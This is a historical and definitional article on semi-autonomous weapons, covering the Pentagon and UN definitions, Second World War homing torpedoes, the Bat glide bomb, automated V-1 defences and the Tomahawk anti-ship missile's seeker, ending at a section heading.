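# Semi-autonomous weapons before modern AI: the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the automated defences of the Cold War

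## What it means for a weapon to select a target

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons carry out part or all of an attack without human input once a person has launched them or switched them on. Armed forces have used them since the Second World War. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), the first one the United States mass-produced was an air-dropped torpedo that steered toward the sound of German submarines and entered combat in May 1943. Homing missiles, automatic guns on warships and computerised air defences followed during the Cold War. These weapons relied on sonar, radar, infrared sensors and fixed rules, not machine learning. Governments and scholars debating rules for autonomous weapons still disagree about what the term covers, and some definitions include weapons that are decades old.

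Much of that disagreement concerns target selection, the decision to attack a particular object. A torpedo that steers itself has not necessarily selected its target, since the airman who dropped it may already have found the submarine. No human chooses the ship that sets off a moored mine, even though the mine cannot steer.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For older weapons, seven steps are more useful: detect, track, identify, select, fire, guide, assess.

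Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot's attack on an aircraft too distant to see, in which people and machines share these steps. The radar detects an object, and a computer follows it from one reading to the next, which gives the pilot a track with a height and a speed. The pilot has no picture of the aircraft, so he identifies it from what the computer shows him, the general situation, and IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. He then selects the aircraft, or group of aircraft, to attack. He fires, and the missile guides itself. Afterwards someone has to assess whether it hit and whether to shoot again.

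If the missile locks on before launch, its seeker (the sensor that detects a target and steers toward it) is already tracking the chosen aircraft when the missile leaves the rail. If it locks on after launch, it flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever in view fits its settings. The pilot cannot recall it. He controls the outcome by choosing when and in which direction to fire, so that only the aircraft he means to hit will be in view when the seeker switches on.

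In this attack, machines do the tracking, the guidance and much of the identification, but the pilot selects the target and fires. Scharre and Horowitz note that in some other systems where a person still chooses the target, computers already rank the targets and time both the shot and the detonation. A mine has almost no automation, but the little it has covers the most important step, choosing the target.

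For this reason they distinguish three things that people mean by "autonomy": how a human relates to the machine, how complex the machine is, and what task it performs. The three vary independently. A toaster and a mine are both simple devices that finish their job without human intervention, but the mine's task makes it dangerous. The terms "in the loop" (the machine stops and waits for a person), "on the loop" (a person watches and can step in) and "out of the loop" (nobody can step in) describe only the human's relation to the machine, so they mean little unless the task is also specified.

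### The categories of Directive 3000.09

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy document also called Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), took effect on 21 November 2012. The department amended it in 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists no later version.

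The current glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". A supervised autonomous weapon is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may do everything else by itself, from finding and ranking candidates to steering into the chosen one. According to Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, a human chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon's target is chosen after a human has activated it.

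The department uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 submunitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each submunition uses its own laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle, then attacks it. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a human picks the group, even though no human picks the individual vehicles. Scharre and Horowitz defend this classification on the practical ground that the submunitions stay in the air so briefly that a crew who dropped them without knowing of a specific group of tanks would waste them.

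The glossary defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use against targets that people have selected. A missile that locks on after launch could meet both definitions, since it will home on any suitable target it finds. The department classes fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from the launcher after release, as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. A missile's category therefore depends partly on the training of the crews who fire it, and cannot be determined by examining the missile alone.

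How the Pentagon classifies a weapon determines whether it needs senior review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select and engage objects and not people. This second exemption closely matches the automatic defences that navies and armies already owned in 2012. For all weapons, the department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. Work points out that, contrary to a common misreading, it does not require a human in or on the loop for every weapon.

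Two small changes between the 2012 and 2023 versions bear on selection. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this seems to matter little because it also defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed. The department also changed the definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, in the 2012 text reproduced by Scharre and Horowitz, to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The older word preserves the distinction between identifying a ship, which a sensor can do, and deciding to sink it.

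### The standard view, the demanding view and the UN text

Lundgren and Wood sort the many rival definitions into two families. On what they call the standard view, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human input at the time. They attribute this view to the Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross refers to autonomy in "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets, so automatic navigation or take-off does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. The phrase was still in diplomatic use in September 2025, when delegates in Geneva were discussing new Red Cross wording on critical functions, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025).

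Old weapons qualify under the standard view because it does not require a device to learn, reason or even contain electronics. Lundgren and Wood list missiles that home on radar emissions, missile-interception systems and land mines among the weapons that have met the definition for decades. They regard this breadth as a defect for most purposes. Read literally, the definition also covers attack dogs, and even a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. Yet it excludes broken weapons, because they cannot select anything. Lundgren and Wood fix the smaller faults by limiting the class to "machine-based" systems and adding "if properly functioning". To address the breadth, they propose a base definition to which users add terms as needed, specifying which functions are automatic, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon can move.

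On the demanding view, a weapon must do more to count as autonomous. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a 2017 document it has since replaced, reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction, and added that it neither had fully autonomous weapons nor planned to develop any. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard gave a fuller version in 2022, defining an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and that exerts physical force on a target. Lundgren and Wood reply that "agent" implies a capacity for responsibility that no machine has, and that an armed drone would stop counting as an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it only to observe. They also argue that adopting the definition would prejudge the debate, since nobody could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites itself unpredictably.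 This last objection seems overstated, because the definition as they quote it doesn't require a weapon to be able to alter its own rules, and any missile that updates its estimate of a target's position is changing its internal states.

A more basic disagreement is whether a definition should cover existing weapons at all. Scharre and Horowitz began in 2015 from the common belief that autonomous weapons, whatever they are, mostly do not exist yet, and concluded that a definition that captures large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Lundgren and Wood hold that a definition should not presuppose whether autonomous weapons already exist. Their rule is better for a historical inquiry, because whether a past weapon chose its own targets is a matter of fact. The two positions are closer than they sound, though, because Scharre and Horowitz themselves count ship and missile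 defences in their automatic modes as supervised autonomous weapons, along with a few older weapons that searched for targets unsupervised. They mainly want to exclude ordinary homing missiles.

In September 2026, a group of government experts that meets at the United Nations adopted by consensus a final report containing a "working characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, this covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by the person operating the system. They find it too broad as well, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. An earlier draft, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

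Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair put two understandings on record, which appear in an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that a system's capability determines whether it falls within the characterization. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The second was that a group of targets determined by the people who plan or carry out an attack, such as a particular formation, differs from a class of objects given to a machine that then works out which ones to attack. A weapon of the latter kind stays within the characterization. The UN group thus distinguishes formations from classes in nearly the same way as the Pentagon, but the two differ on intention, which matters most for the homing missile.

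### A bomb, a missile and a mine

Three simple weapons illustrate where the definitions agree and where they are hard to apply. The table shows who or what performs each step in a typical use.

| Step | Laser-guided bomb | Heat-seeking air-to-air missile | Pressure-activated land mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Aircrew or ground troops | Pilot, often with radar | Pressure switch |
| Track | Person aiming the laser | Seeker | None |
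| Identify | Aircrew or ground troops | Pilot | None |
| Select | Aircrew or ground troops | Pilot | No human; any sufficient weight |
| Fire | Aircrew | Pilot | Pressure switch |
| Guide | Bomb, toward the laser spot | Missile | None |
| Assess | Aircrew or ground troops | Pilot | None |

A person clearly selects the target of a laser-guided bomb, because the bomb steers toward a spot of light that an aircraft or soldiers on the ground hold on the target. The Department of Defense excludes such bombs from Directive 3000.09 as munitions that an operator guides by hand, whereas Work lists laser-guided weapons as fire-and-forget. The two descriptions conflict over guidance, but under both a human chose what to hit.

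A heat-seeking missile such as the American AIM-9, which first saw combat in 1958, is harder to classify. The early seekers responded to heat and could not tell an enemy's exhaust from a friend's. Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot has picked out an aircraft before firing. If a pilot fired one into a cloud in the hope that something was there, the pilot would have selected nothing, although the missile would be the same. Scharre and Horowitz answer that pilots do not do this, because a missile with so little time in the air would almost always miss. That is a good reason to expect sensible use, but it depends on the missile's limited fuel as much as on the pilot's judgment. The missile's status under the UN text is less certain. A test of capability covers it, while the chair's remark about groups that people have determined for themselves seems to exclude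 it.

The land mine is a hard case for every definition. No human selects its victim, so on the standard view it is one of the oldest autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive. Scharre and Horowitz report that most discussions also leave them out, because mines are simple, predictable and stationary, and whoever lays them knows where they are. These are reasons to think a mine is easier to control than a roaming weapon, but they do not show that a human chose the target. The UN group's use of the verb "identify" may be a better reason to exclude land mines, since a pressure plate only measures weight, but it would not exclude a naval mine that recognises the sound of a submarine.

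### Five questions for any weapon

Five questions show what people handed over to a given machine, from the homing torpedo to computerised air defence, more exactly than a category name does.

1. What did the human know about the target? A pilot may have identified one aircraft. A soldier who lays a mine knows only a place. Between them lies the crew who fire at a ship on the strength of an old position report, as with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which experts still classify in different ways.

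2. What class of object could the machine attack? Work describes American autonomous weapons that compared each candidate with a stored library of approved targets and would not attack anything outside it. Such a library is only as good as the difference between the signatures in it and those of everything else in the area.

3. Over what area could it attack? A wider search takes in more objects that nobody has examined. The directive accordingly requires that weapons finish their engagements within an area that fits the intentions of commander and operator.

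4. For how long? Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both home on radar emissions. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew must fire it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours and look for one. The longer flight changes what the human has to know, even if the sensor is no cleverer.

5. Could anyone stop it? Some missiles accept new orders in flight and others do not. With a supervised defensive system the operator may be able to halt only the next shot, because the first is over before he can react. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that where a machine decides in nanoseconds, on information the supervisor cannot get at, the person on the loop is in practice out of it.

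## Homing weapons and automatic guns of the Second World War

A homing weapon steers itself over the last part of its path, after a person has chosen the target, or at least its likely position, and launched the weapon towards it. Navies wanted such weapons because a small aiming error causes a wider miss at longer range. At 4,000 yards, an error of one degree puts a torpedo 70 yards off course, enough to miss a warship approaching bow-on. A homing torpedo only has to pass close enough for its seeker to detect the ship.

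According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, designers discussed homing torpedoes early in the twentieth century, but the electronics needed to build one weren't good enough until the mid-1930s. They chose sound as the most practical signal to follow under water. A passive seeker picks up noise from the target itself, mostly from bubbles collapsing around its propellers. An active seeker sends out a pulse and steers toward the echo. The American homing torpedoes that reached combat during the war were all passive, as was the main German one. A passive torpedo had to run slowly to keep its own noise from masking the target's.

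### The Mark 24 "Fido"

In late 1941 the US Navy asked for a small anti-submarine torpedo that aircraft could drop. German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking more than 170,000 tons of Allied merchant shipping a month, and aircraft were sinking very few U-boats. Bell Telephone Laboratories and Harvard University's underwater sound laboratory built competing versions and shared their results. Bell alone made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942. The result was the Mark 24, code-named Fido, which the navy called a mine to conceal what it was. It was seven feet long, weighed 680 pounds and carried 92 pounds of explosive. A battery-powered electric motor drove it at about 12 knots for roughly ten minutes.

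Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around the middle of the torpedo's body, at the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone. The circuits amplified the left and right signals, turned them into steady voltages and subtracted one from the other. The difference turned the rudder toward the louder side, and a larger difference turned it further. As the torpedo swung to face the sound, the difference shrank and the rudder returned to centre. The top and bottom hydrophones controlled climbing and diving in the same way, helped by a depth gauge and a pendulum that measured the torpedo's tilt.

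Once in the water, Fido circled at a preset depth until the sound passed a threshold, then homed in using its hydrophones. The crew therefore had to drop it close to a submarine they had already found. It could overtake a submerged U-boat but not one running on the surface, and its battery limited the search to about 4,000 yards of travel. Work counts Fido as semi-autonomous because the crew had chosen the target beforehand.

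Fido's circuits could not distinguish a U-boat's propellers from those of an Allied destroyer. To keep the torpedo away from ships on the surface, its designers made the depth gauge and pendulum override the hydrophones if it rose above about 40 feet. This also prevented it from attacking surfaced U-boats. Allied rules barred aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes while working alongside surface ships that were hunting submarines. Accidents still happened. The Naval Submarine League records that a homing torpedo chased the British escort carrier HMS *Biter*.

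According to Jolie's 1978 torpedo history for the US Naval Underwater Systems Center, the Allies launched about 340 Fidos, 204 of them at submarines. They sank 37 submarines and damaged 18, so 18 percent of the attacks on submarines ended in a sinking. Aircraft depth charges sank 9.5 percent of the U-boats they were used against. Jolie compares that rate with a higher figure for Fido, 22 percent, based on 31 sinkings in 142 attacks by American forces alone. The higher figure is doubtful because other tabulations with the same totals give 31 as the number of German submarines that Fido sank for all the Allies, with six Japanese submarines making up the rest. The 18 percent figure is safer, but the comparison is still imperfect because crews could drop depth charges on a surfaced U-boat and could use Fido only against a submerged one.

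Accounts also disagree about the first success. NUSC dates it to July 1943, with the sinking of U-160. The Naval Submarine League, like Work, puts the debut in May, and credits a US Navy patrol aircraft with sinking U-640 on 14 May. Some historians think this aircraft sank U-657 instead, and others credit the first success to a British aircraft that damaged U-456 the day before. The May date looks secure, but the identity of the submarine is uncertain. The confusion is unsurprising because the weapon attacks under water, where the crew that dropped it cannot watch.

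### The T5 and the noisemakers

Germany's T5 acoustic torpedo had the opposite task. U-boats fired it at ships, above all at convoy escorts. German crews called it *Zaunkönig* (wren) and the Allies called it the Gnat. The chapter *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, a US Navy analysis (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946), explains why it suited escorts. They were poor targets for ordinary torpedoes because they were small, nimble and often heading straight at the U-boat, but their speed made them loud. A ship at 15 knots was detectable about five times as far away as the same ship at 7 knots.

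In June 1944 American ships captured U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard, which let engineers take the weapon apart. Two hydrophones in its plastic nose pointed 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. A switch connected them alternately to a single amplifier, 108 times a second, and the circuits compared the results. When the signal from one side was stronger by two or three decibels (up to twice the power), the rudder turned hard to that side and stayed there until the other side became stronger. Because its rudder did not move gradually, as Fido's did, the torpedo weaved towards its target.

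The captain chose the target, but the crew also had to set, before firing, what the torpedo would do if it lost the target's sound minutes later. For a shot from ahead, they set it to keep turning in a tight circle, because it would often pass behind the ship on its first approach and need to come round again. For a shot from behind, they set it to return to its original course, because circling would leave it too far astern to catch up.

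U-boats first used the T5 in strength on 20–22 September 1943, against two North Atlantic convoys. The Germans claimed 12 escorts and nine merchant ships sunk, but the real losses were three escorts and six merchant ships. Sternhell and Thorndike could confidently attribute only two of the escort sinkings, and the damage to another escort, to acoustic torpedoes. The German claims were probably too high partly because submerged crews often had only the sound of an explosion to go by.

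The Allies had a countermeasure almost ready, because they already swept acoustic mines with a pair of parallel steel bars that clattered together as a ship towed them. About 200 yards behind an escort, the bars were far louder than its propellers, so a torpedo homing on the loudest sound would steer toward them. The British version, Foxer, used two noisemakers side by side, the American FXR used one, and Canada had its own model, CAT.

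Whether one noisemaker was enough depended on how well the torpedo picked up sound from behind. A torpedo that ran over the noisemaker from astern would have the noisemaker behind it and the ship in front. If its hydrophones picked up almost no sound from the rear, it would home on the ship even though the ship was quieter. The British towed two noisemakers so that, after the torpedo passed one, the other would still be off to its side. American analysts worked out the likely paths on paper and judged a single, louder noisemaker sufficient. Measurements on captured torpedoes in August 1944 cast doubt on that judgment, because the response astern was 42 decibels below the maximum, much weaker than the analysts had assumed.

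In October the Americans ran the captured T5s against towed noisemakers in 20 trials. The best American model protected the ship well, and the torpedoes never ran directly over it. They swung from side to side so widely that at 15 knots or more they couldn't overtake it. Sternhell and Thorndike report that the cause became clear only after the war. The clattering bars produced sharp peaks of sound that upset the torpedo's circuits. Near the noisemaker, the rudder therefore reversed only at a difference of more than 12 decibels, instead of two or three. Nobody had designed the noisemaker to have this effect, which partly explains why a single one worked.

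The noisemaker's cable hampered the escort's movements, its noise interfered with the ship's sonar, and a U-boat could hear it from a long way off. Speed was a defence without these drawbacks, but few ships were fast enough to use it. The T5 ran at 24½ knots, but weaving slowed its progress toward a moving ship to about 19½, so a ship making 20 knots or more was safe from almost any shot except one from straight ahead.

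The T5's hit rate is uncertain because historians disagree on how many the U-boats fired. Without full German records, Sternhell and Thorndike listed 51 probable hits, 32 on escorts and other anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant vessels. Seven of the ships were towing a noisemaker when hit. *Surface Ships defences*, a page on Gregory's naval-history website, cites German records of 464 fired and 77 hits, or 17 percent. Other accounts also give 77 hits but put the number fired at about 650 or 700, for a hit rate of 12 or 11 percent.

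These figures don't measure how well the noisemakers worked. The Allies mostly learned of a T5 when it hit something, so torpedoes that followed a noisemaker until their batteries died left no trace in Allied records. Many others were probably duds. Sternhell and Thorndike also mention a report that U-boat captains had orders not to fire a T5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. If captains obeyed, the noisemakers prevented attacks without decoying any torpedoes. T5 hits on anti-submarine ships sank them 44 percent of the time, against 84 percent for other torpedo hits, probably because a weapon that steers for the propellers tends to damage only the stern.

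### Torpedoes that turned back

A torpedo set to circle could come back toward the U-boat that fired it and home on that boat's propellers. The designers therefore added an enabling run, an initial stretch in which the hydrophones did not control the rudder. It lasted 500 metres, according to a firing table that the Allies recovered from a scuttled U-boat. The table also set minimum firing ranges so that the target's propellers would be at least 200 metres ahead when homing began. At a shorter distance, the torpedo might run past the ship before its hydrophones detected it.

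The remaining safeguards were procedures for the crew to follow. An order on firing without the periscope, reproduced in translation by the U-boat Archive, told captains to dive to at least 50 metres directly after the shot. Other accounts mention an order to go to 60 metres and fall completely silent. Diving took the boat out of the torpedo's path, since the T5 ran at a fixed shallow depth and steered only left and right. Silence removed the sound that would attract it. Another order in the U-boat Archive forbade firing at any submarine that the crew had not definitely identified as an enemy, in case German boats were operating nearby.

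Historians have suspected that a few U-boats sank themselves with their own torpedoes, but the evidence is thin. U-972 vanished in the North Atlantic around the start of 1944, and one explanation was a circling T5. Nobody survived and nobody has found the wreck, and historians now tend to think that Allied warships sank the boat. Divers found U-869 off New Jersey in 1991. The damage around its control room looked to them like the work of a torpedo, and a naval historian suggested to them that one of the boat's own torpedoes had come back. Other investigators credit two American escort ships that attacked a contact in the area in February 1945, and the damage does not settle which explanation is right. The best evidence of the danger is that U-862 had to crash-dive to escape its own torpedo. T5s do seem to have turned back on the boats that fired them, but there is no proof that one sank a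 U-boat this way.

### The Bat glide bomb

The US Navy's Bat was an unpowered glider that carried a 1,000-pound bomb and homed in on ships with a small radar in its nose. Work calls it the first autonomous radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb used in combat. Patrol bombers took it into action in the Pacific in 1945.

The aircraft's crew first found a ship on their own radar, usually from many miles away. Before release, an operator pointed the Bat's radar at the ship and locked it on to the echo. After release, the Bat sent out its own pulses, measured the direction of the returning echo, and steered to keep it ahead. The aircraft could turn away at once. The operator chose a target more definitely than a Fido crew did, because he picked one particular echo and the weapon locked on to it before release.

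The operator picked a spot of light on a screen. The spot showed the target's distance and direction, and its brightness perhaps gave a rough idea of size. It did not show whose ship it was, or even whether it was a ship rather than a rock. The crew had to know from other sources that only enemy vessels were in that stretch of water.

The radar lock could also shift to the wrong object. A radar separates objects by distance, which it measures from the time the echo takes to return, and by direction, which it takes from where the beam is pointing. A small antenna has a wide beam. A ten-degree beam, for example, is about three and a half miles across at a distance of 20 miles. Two ships inside the beam at nearly the same distance return effectively one echo, and a coastline returns many. The Bat worked best against a lone ship in open water, and echoes from land easily diverted it from a ship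 close to shore. By 1945 much of the remaining Japanese shipping kept close to shore, so the Bat had few good targets.

Torpedo designers had the same problem with active homing. The sea surface, the bottom and the water all return echoes, and an early active torpedo would often have homed on them. The engineers of the experimental American Mark 22 made its receiver ignore everything for the first 40 milliseconds after each pulse, then gradually raised its sensitivity. This removed many false echoes, but the torpedo still could not distinguish one ship from another.

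### A signal is not an identity

Fido's hydrophones measured which side was louder and the Bat's radar measured where an echo came from, but neither measurement identified the target's nationality. The Mark 27 torpedo, called Cutie, shows this most clearly. American submarines fired it at Japanese escorts from 1944. It was a Fido with very few changes. Engineers added rails to fit a larger tube and some controls for starting and arming it, and they replaced the ceiling switch with a floor switch. The seeker was essentially the same, so the depth switch determined which vessels the torpedo attacked. Fido attacked submarines because its ceiling switch prevented it from homing near the surface. Cutie's floor switch prevented it from homing at depth, which limited it to ships and protected the submarine that had fired it. Crews fired 106 and scored 33 hits, which sank 24 ships.

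Safety therefore had to come from outside the seeker, and commanders used both physical limits and rules for the crew because neither was sufficient. A depth ceiling or an enabling run worked even when the crew were wrong about who was nearby, but it protected enemies as well as friends. A U-boat could escape Fido by staying on the surface, and an escort could be too close for a T5 to attack. A rule, such as the ban on dropping Fido near friendly surface forces, required no hardware and could be changed quickly, but it relied on the crew knowing where their own side was.

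Decoys let the defender exploit the same weakness. A torpedo that steered toward a pair of steel bars was working as designed, because it homed on the loudest source of the right kind of sound, and the Allies' bars were louder than the ship. Later designers narrowed the range of signals to which a weapon would respond. The CAPTOR mine, for example, ignored surface ships. Even so, some later anti-ship missiles hit the wrong vessel.

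### The guns against the V-1

In 1944, machines took over most of the work of aiming anti-aircraft guns and timing the burst of their shells, though the shells did not steer themselves. The change was prompted by the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead that Germany began launching at London in June. It flew at about 350 miles an hour, too fast for many fighters to catch, and low enough to leave gunners little time.

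The guns relied on three devices. The first was the SCR-584, an American radar. Once an operator had found a V-1 on the screen and selected it, the radar followed it automatically. The radar's beam rotated slightly off-centre, so a target to one side returned a stronger echo at one point of each rotation than at the opposite point. Motors turned the antenna until the echo was equally strong throughout the rotation. Fido worked in much the same way, comparing the signals from its two hydrophones and turning until they matched.

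The radar fed the bomb's position to the M-9 director, a computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories that represented distances and speeds as voltages. A V-1 covered nearly a mile in ten seconds, so the director had to calculate where the bomb would be when the shell arrived. If the bomb is at position *X* and moves with velocity *V*, that place is *P* = *X* + *Vt*, where *t* is the shell's time of flight. Because *t* depends on the distance to *P*, the director had to find consistent values for *t* and *P* and keep updating them as the bomb moved. Motors then swung the gun to the calculated direction while the crew loaded and fired.

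The last device was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the nose of the shell. It sent out a continuous signal and set off the shell when the reflection from a nearby object became strong enough. Older fuzes went off after a time the crew had to set before firing, and a small error in that setting wasted a well-aimed shell.

In mid-July 1944 the British moved their guns from the hills south of London to the coast. Accounts of the campaign usually say that the guns shot down 17 percent of the bombs that entered the coastal belt in the first week after the move and 74 percent in the last week of August. Another series, which counts only the targets the guns engaged, rises from 24 to 79 percent over four weeks. Both show a very large improvement, but not all of it was due to the machines. The new radars, directors and fuzes arrived in quantity at about the time of the move, but the coast also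 gave the radars a clearer view, and the crews were getting steadily more practice.

The V-1 was also an unusually predictable target. The director's calculation relied on the bomb holding its course and speed while the shell was in the air. A pilot under fire would have turned, but the V-1 had no pilot, so the calculation was nearly always right.

The fuze would burst near anything that reflected its signal, including a British fighter in pursuit, and the radar would track a fighter as readily as a bomb, so commanders divided up the sky. Fighters hunted the bombs over the Channel and again inland, but stayed out of a strip along the coast where the gunners could fire freely. Identification was easy there because almost anything fast and low that came in from the sea was a V-1. This worked as long as every friendly pilot knew where the strip was and kept out of it.

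## How the Tomahawk anti-ship missile searched for a ship

The operator of a Bat glide bomb locked its radar on to a ship before releasing it. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM), which entered US Navy service in the early 1980s, was launched with its radar off and its target far beyond the horizon. It flew for up to half an hour towards where the crew expected the ship to be, then searched for it. The missile had no radio link, so the crew could not correct its course or call it back. It attacked a ship that its own seeker found, which might not be the one the crew had chosen.

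In *Outlaw Shark*, a history of the navy's first experiments with firing at such long range, Holland writes that a large surface warship's own sensors reached about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10. (A nautical mile is 1.15 land miles.) The TASM could reach a ship about 250 nautical miles away, so the crews firing it depended on over-the-horizon targeting, in which satellites, aircraft and listening stations located the ship and a communications network passed on the report.

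### The seeker from Harpoon

In 1971, Soviet warships armed with long-range missiles deployed to the Mediterranean, and American officers began to worry about their aircraft carriers. The navy was already developing a smaller anti-ship missile, Harpoon, for ships, submarines and aircraft. Hatch, Luber and Walker, in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, describe it as a "launch and leave", or fire-and-forget, weapon. Harpoon flies a planned course very low over the water. It holds its height using a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the surface. Near the target, it switches on a radar seeker, searches, locks on to an echo and steers into the source.

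As with the Bat, the radar had to separate a ship's echo from other echoes, especially those from waves. Engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre of Johns Hopkins University, put experimental radars into a Second World War B-25 bomber and flew it as low as 50 feet to record echoes from the sea and from ships. The recordings suggested that a radar that keeps changing frequency would work better. Echoes from many waves combine differently at each frequency, so a false peak at one frequency tends to vanish at the next, while a ship's echo stays where it is. Changing frequency also makes the radar harder to jam. According to a US Navy training manual, *Harpoon Antiship Cruise*, the missile could also home passively when the enemy tried to jam it.

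Sources differ on how far the early Harpoon could fly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Weapon Choice* gives an initial range of 30 miles, and Holland gives about 60. Harpoon cruised at roughly the Tomahawk's speed of 475 knots, so it would cover even 60 nautical miles in under eight minutes. A ship making 30 knots moves less than four miles in that time, so it would still be close to where the crew had last located it. Harpoon therefore did not need to search a wide area, and the crew could enter just a bearing for a nearby target, or a bearing and a range for a distant one.

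Submarine officers wanted a missile with a longer range and a heavier warhead than Harpoon. Hatch and his co-authors recount that the laboratory studied a larger missile for them and found that Harpoon's seeker would fit it. In the same studies, the laboratory found that a second version could carry a nuclear warhead to targets on land. Accounts differ on which version came first. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the Tomahawk as originally an anti-ship missile, while *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, describes it as a nuclear missile that the navy later adapted. The two projects seem to have run side by side from 1972.

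The land-attack Tomahawk flew to a fixed place and corrected its course by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The anti-ship version shared its design but could not rely on this method, which does not work over water, and its target could move. It used a seeker from a missile that flew for a few minutes, though its own airframe could fly for hundreds of miles.

According to Holland, the planners first wanted a range of 140 miles. Soviet anti-ship missiles could reach 250, so Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, extended the range to more than 300 nautical miles by using the land-attack version's more fuel-efficient engine. At 475 knots, a flight of 140 nautical miles takes about 18 minutes, in which a 30-knot ship can move 9 miles. A flight of 300 nautical miles takes 38 minutes, in which the ship can move 19. The longer flight made the target's position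 on arrival uncertain, so the missile needed a way to search for it.

### From launch to impact

Shortly before launch, the crew loaded the target's bearing and estimated distance into the missile. According to Hatch and colleagues, the weapons control system on a surface ship showed known shipping beyond the horizon, selected a search pattern to suit the target report, and calculated the probability of success before the crew fired. The estimate's usefulness depended on the quality of the report.

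A solid-fuel booster launched the roughly 20-foot missile from an armoured box on deck or from a submerged submarine's torpedo tube. Fins and wings unfolded, an air intake opened on the underside, the booster dropped away, and a small turbofan engine took over. The missile then descended to low altitude and flew along the bearing.

For this part of the flight, the missile kept its seeker off and used inertial guidance, which works out position by measuring the missile's own movements and needs no outside signal. The navy's training manual *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* explains that low flight kept the missile out of sight of enemy radar. Kopp's *Cruise Missiles* (1985) adds that low flight also hid the position of the launching ship.

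As the missile approached the target area, it climbed steeply, switched on its radar and began to fly a preprogrammed pattern. It had to climb because radar travels in nearly straight lines and the sea curves away. The radar horizon is about 12 nautical miles off at 100 feet and nearly 40 at 1,000 feet, but climbing also exposed the missile to the enemy's radar.

The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes the search path as serpentine. Weaving from side to side lets a missile with a forward-looking seeker cover a wider strip of sea than flying straight would. The Tomahawk searched with both its active radar and a passive receiver that picked up radar signals from ships.

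The active radar could find any ship, but its echo did not reliably show what kind of ship it was. The passive receiver was meant to help identify it. Naval Gazing explains that the navy wanted the missile to respond to radar emissions typical of the intended target, so that it would not be wasted on a merchant ship or the wrong member of an enemy formation. This worked only if the target had its radar on, and the receiver could pick out only the kinds of emission its designers had prepared it for. The blog also passes on reports that engineers had permanently set the receiver for one radar, carried by the Soviet Moskva-class helicopter carriers, and calls this a very odd choice because the Soviet Union built only two of them.

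Once the seeker locked on to a ship, the missile descended to just above the waves. It could climb briefly to update its fix on the target, or circle round to attack from an unexpected direction. It then hit the ship in the side, or climbed at the last moment and dived on to it. Its warhead weighed 1,000 pounds, twice as much as Harpoon's.

Kopp reports that the seeker was reputed to pick out high-value targets, but that the missile had apparently had difficulty telling targets apart. It carried no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Even with IFF, it would have had trouble with neutral shipping, because merchant ships have no equipment to answer a military challenge. The strength of the echo was also a poor guide, because a large tanker can return a stronger echo than a destroyer.

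### The search patterns and the test of 1976

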